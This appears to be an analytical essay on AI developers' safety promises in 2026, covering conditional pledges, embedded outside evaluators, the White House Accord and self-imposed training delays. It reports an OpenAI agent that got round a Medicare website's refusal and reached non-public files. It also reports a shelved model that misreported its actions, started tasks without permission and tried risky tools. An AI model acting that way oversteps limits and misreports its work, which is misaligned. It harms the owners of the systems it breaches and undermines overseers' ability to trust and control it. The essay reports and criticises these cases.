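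These clauses somewhat resemble the strategies that sustain cooperation in game theory, because each company in effect warns its rivals that they will not benefit from carelessness for long. Including such a clause is also more honest than making an absolute promise that the company expects to drop under pressure.

But promises that let a company relax its safeguards when a rival does can spread one company's failure to all the others. Suppose each of five developers independently has a 5% chance in any year of releasing a dangerous model without proper safeguards. If every developer relaxes as soon as any other does, each promise's chance of failing rises from 5% to about 23%, because one careless release is enough for all five to relax. A developer may also misjudge a rival's release, since it can't see the rival's safeguards clearly and has an interest in thinking them poor.

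OpenAI's extra conditions reduce this danger, but OpenAI decides for itself whether they are met. An alliance could do more by having a neutral body decide whether a member had released an unsafe model, and by fining that member before anyone else lowered a safeguard.

A company can also make a promise to slow down conditional on all its rivals doing the same. *Same Song, New Ticker*, published in the newsletter Tech Trenches, reports that Anthropic made such a pledge in June 2026 and calls it a promise the company would never have to keep, because one rival would always refuse. That is harsh, since a conditional offer can help rivals coordinate, but requiring every rival to agree does give the most reluctant one a veto.

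### The Medicare breach that OpenAI reported late

On 18 June 2026, during an internal test, an OpenAI agent was looking for figures on Australia's spending on medicines. When a website of Medicare, the national health insurance system, refused it some of the information, the agent found a way round the block and reached non-public files. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August and told the Australian agency on 10 September, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. (KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) dates the breach to July, but OpenAI itself puts it in June.)

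In the reported delay of nearly three months, OpenAI therefore didn't know about the breach for the first 54 days and knew about it for the remaining 30. The first period shows weak monitoring, while the second is the better test of willingness to disclose. Those 30 days are twice the 15 that California allows for reporting a critical safety incident, though this breach might not have met that law's definition.

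OpenAI said it spent those 30 days "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI then wrote to a public mailbox that staff checked once a day. The agent had seen aggregate statistics and file names, but nobody has found that it reached patients' records.

It's hard to say which promise OpenAI broke. In 2023 it had agreed to share information about risks with governments, but the agreement set no deadline. Six days after its email to Australia, it published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, cases in which its models act against their instructions or evade oversight. The first six reports left out the Australian breach. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* suggests that the omission was by design, because cases affecting other organisations go on a "Slow Track",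 with a first notice "as soon as possible". It is sensible to keep a security hole out of the news until its owner has closed it, but that doesn't justify a delay in telling the owner.

OpenAI also had business at stake in Australia, where it is involved in building a huge data centre near Sydney, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*. No public evidence shows that this caused the delay. The delay made the episode more damaging for OpenAI. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese publicly rebuked the company, and a task force was set up to examine whether it had committed a crime.

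OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company would now notify affected parties immediately, and that it had learned it was "better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026)). Outsiders can check this new promise more easily than the old one, provided OpenAI keeps disclosing when it discovered each breach.

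### The model OpenAI didn't release

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September, the day before its annual developers' conference, it confirmed that it would not. The model misreported its actions to users more often than its predecessor had. It also started tasks without asking permission and tried to use outside tools when this might have been unsafe, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within what users had authorised and on describing its work to them (TheWrap's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*).

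The promise behind this decision was OpenAI's general commitment to hold released models to a high standard. OpenAI both set the standard and judged whether its models met it, so outsiders can't tell whether it has released other models with similar faults.

Giving up the finished model probably cost OpenAI less money than the headlines implied. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before, and a spokesperson said others would follow soon (Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*). The company also expected to train later models from the same base.

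The timing also makes the decision weaker evidence that OpenAI was sincere. Albanese had revealed the Medicare breach four days earlier, and releasing a new model that deceived its users could have been a commercial disaster. Suppose a sincere company would have held the model back 80% of the time, and a company that cared only about profit would have done so 40% of the time in a week like that. An outsider who initially saw a 50% chance that OpenAI was sincere should then raise that estimate to 67%. In a quiet month, when the profit-seeking company might have held the model back only 10% of the time, the same decision would have raised the estimate to 89%.

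### Letting evaluators in

In an essay published on 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether Anthropic followed its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic took 33 days to announce an arrangement with six METR staff. The talks were difficult because a developer's most valuable secrets are often relevant to judging its risks. Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published, but a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

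OpenAI took 65 days to sign agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which it did on 16 November. Apollo has published the most detailed terms, and they differ a good deal from METR's terms at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people, with office space and company computers | Six people for four months |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged material and, in general, model architecture | Information it says is too risky, too difficult to provide, or commercially protected |
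| Talking to employees | Staff may share information much as they would with a colleague | OpenAI approves staff in advance, and must know before Apollo has a substantive talk with anyone else |
| Publishing | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports, which can use what employees said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| Redactions | Narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR may say in public whether each was justified | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

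The other three agreements at OpenAI are also limited. METR's assessments there are narrower than the kind it had proposed in October, and OpenAI must approve the materials Transluce uses and the researchers it speaks to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. Goodfire will study models' internal workings during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish its findings.

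Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to interview staff. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

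OpenAI has therefore delivered less than Altman promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz noted that the company presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge. He still thought it had chosen good evaluators and deserved credit for acting voluntarily.

Anthropic came much closer to keeping its pledge as worded, but some of what it promised was already happening. METR had reviewed an unredacted Anthropic risk report by March (METR, 2026), and its researchers were working inside the company from 12 August, a month before the pledge. Under the new terms, METR depends less on what Anthropic chooses to write down. Mowshowitz argued in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) that neither company has given the full access it promised, because each has intellectual property to protect.

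On 5 November, METR reported its first major finding, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, mostly because Anthropic's own AI was speeding up the research. Anthropic let this finding appear even though it was awkward for the company, but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers can now learn a conclusion they might never have heard otherwise, but they have to take METR's word for much of the reasoning.

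Both companies choose who evaluates them, and the evaluators' main way to influence the companies is to publish what they find. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology doubted that publication would be enough. She told Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that outside testers can't change how companies behave without other tools, such as a requirement that companies fix the faults testers find.

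### What leaders called for in September and what they signed

Embedded evaluators were the first of Amodei's three steps. He also wanted frontier developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He wanted governments to seek similar agreements with China and other authoritarian states. He used "pacing" to mean taking enough time to make each model safe, without halting training. His main reasons were that AI had begun to speed up AI research and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

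Altman agreed that progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be", and said his company needn't wait for a law or an antitrust exemption to work on safety (Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". He later added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new abilities from the public (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). He also suggested that the leading American and Chinese developers test one another's models before release.

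Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, Amodei, Musk and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord. According to Nautilus, the critic Gary Marcus pointed out on X that the accord contains nothing about pacing.

| Proposal in September | In the Accord of 29 September | By early December |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators with employee-like access | An external auditor, with no stated level of access | METR at Anthropic, and four assessors with less access at OpenAI |
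| Common safety standards | Regular meetings to work on them | None adopted |
| A slower pace | Nothing | Delays that Anthropic and OpenAI chose for themselves |
| Rivals test one another's models | Nothing | No agreement to do so |

The signatories needed terms that Meta, Nvidia and President Trump would accept, so the Accord is weak evidence that Amodei or Altman had changed his mind.

Anthropic and OpenAI have each slowed down more on their own than they agreed to in the Accord. OpenAI temporarily stopped training some of its most advanced models shortly before the signing, after its security failures. On 30 November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He also wrote that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training any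 new frontier model before using it in research to make later models more capable.

UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers had moved from improving models' abilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees would follow. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei acknowledged that it would make up for some of the lost time.

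Amodei also said that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. That pause can't have been complete, because the company had put updated models on sale three weeks earlier.

The writer at Tech Trenches objected that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original schedule or could see when training began. That's largely right, but the same writer found one useful piece of outside evidence. In a filing for its stock market listing on 26 October, Anthropic had already told investors that it was delaying a new model by more than a month. A false statement there could expose the company to lawsuits, so investors had more reason to believe in the delay than readers of an essay did, even though nobody can check the exact dates.

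OpenAI published a statement on the same day. Altman and Brockman called for limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people, and asked every frontier developer to commit to never building it if doing so would mean losing control. They gave no threshold, date or means of enforcement. As a promise, this was weaker than Altman's September pledge on evaluators, which at least included something outsiders could look for.

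### Can one company slow down alone?

Companies often defend these retreats by arguing that if one developer slows down alone, it loses its lead to less careful rivals and makes nobody safer. Kaplan gave this reason for dropping the pledge to pause. Fudenberg and Koh's model supports the argument under some conditions, since a leader in the model can do slightly worse by slowing down while its rival keeps racing.

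The argument doesn't explain several of the failures above. Google could have published its safety report on time whatever OpenAI was doing, and OpenAI could have emailed Australia in August without a competitor overtaking it. The argument explains the missing computing power for alignment research a little better, since providing it would have taken chips away from products and future models.

Companies have also slowed down alone. OpenAI gave up a release, and Anthropic delayed a training run. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. These delays didn't ruin either company. Anthropic's shares rose by about 10% on the day he announced the latest one. But index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what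 investors thought of the delay.

The defence is much stronger for larger steps. Amodei recommends a law requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build its successor. Business Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* pointed out that Anthropic has imposed a wait of only 14 days on itself. Suppose each new model speeds up research by 20% and a developer trains four a year. A 14-day wait would lose it about 11 days of research a year, and a 90-day wait about 72. A company might accept the smaller loss alone, but the larger one would let any rival that didn't wait gain more than two months on it each year. Few companies would accept that without a law or a joint promise they trusted.

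Amodei similarly warns in his November essay against treating big technology companies' promises to police themselves as "a complete solution". He also believes that a company acting alone can lead others to follow, because recruits and customers start asking rivals for the same thing. Altman's quick promise to match Anthropic on evaluators is some evidence for this. But OpenAI's narrower terms two months later suggest that rivals may copy the announcement more fully than the practice.

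Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to joint action by the largest developers because a few powerful companies from one country would be setting limits for everyone else. His objection applies less to steps that a company takes alone and lets outsiders check. METR's staff probably already have enough access to see whether Anthropic observes its 14-day wait, but Anthropic hasn't said that anyone will check it or publish the result.
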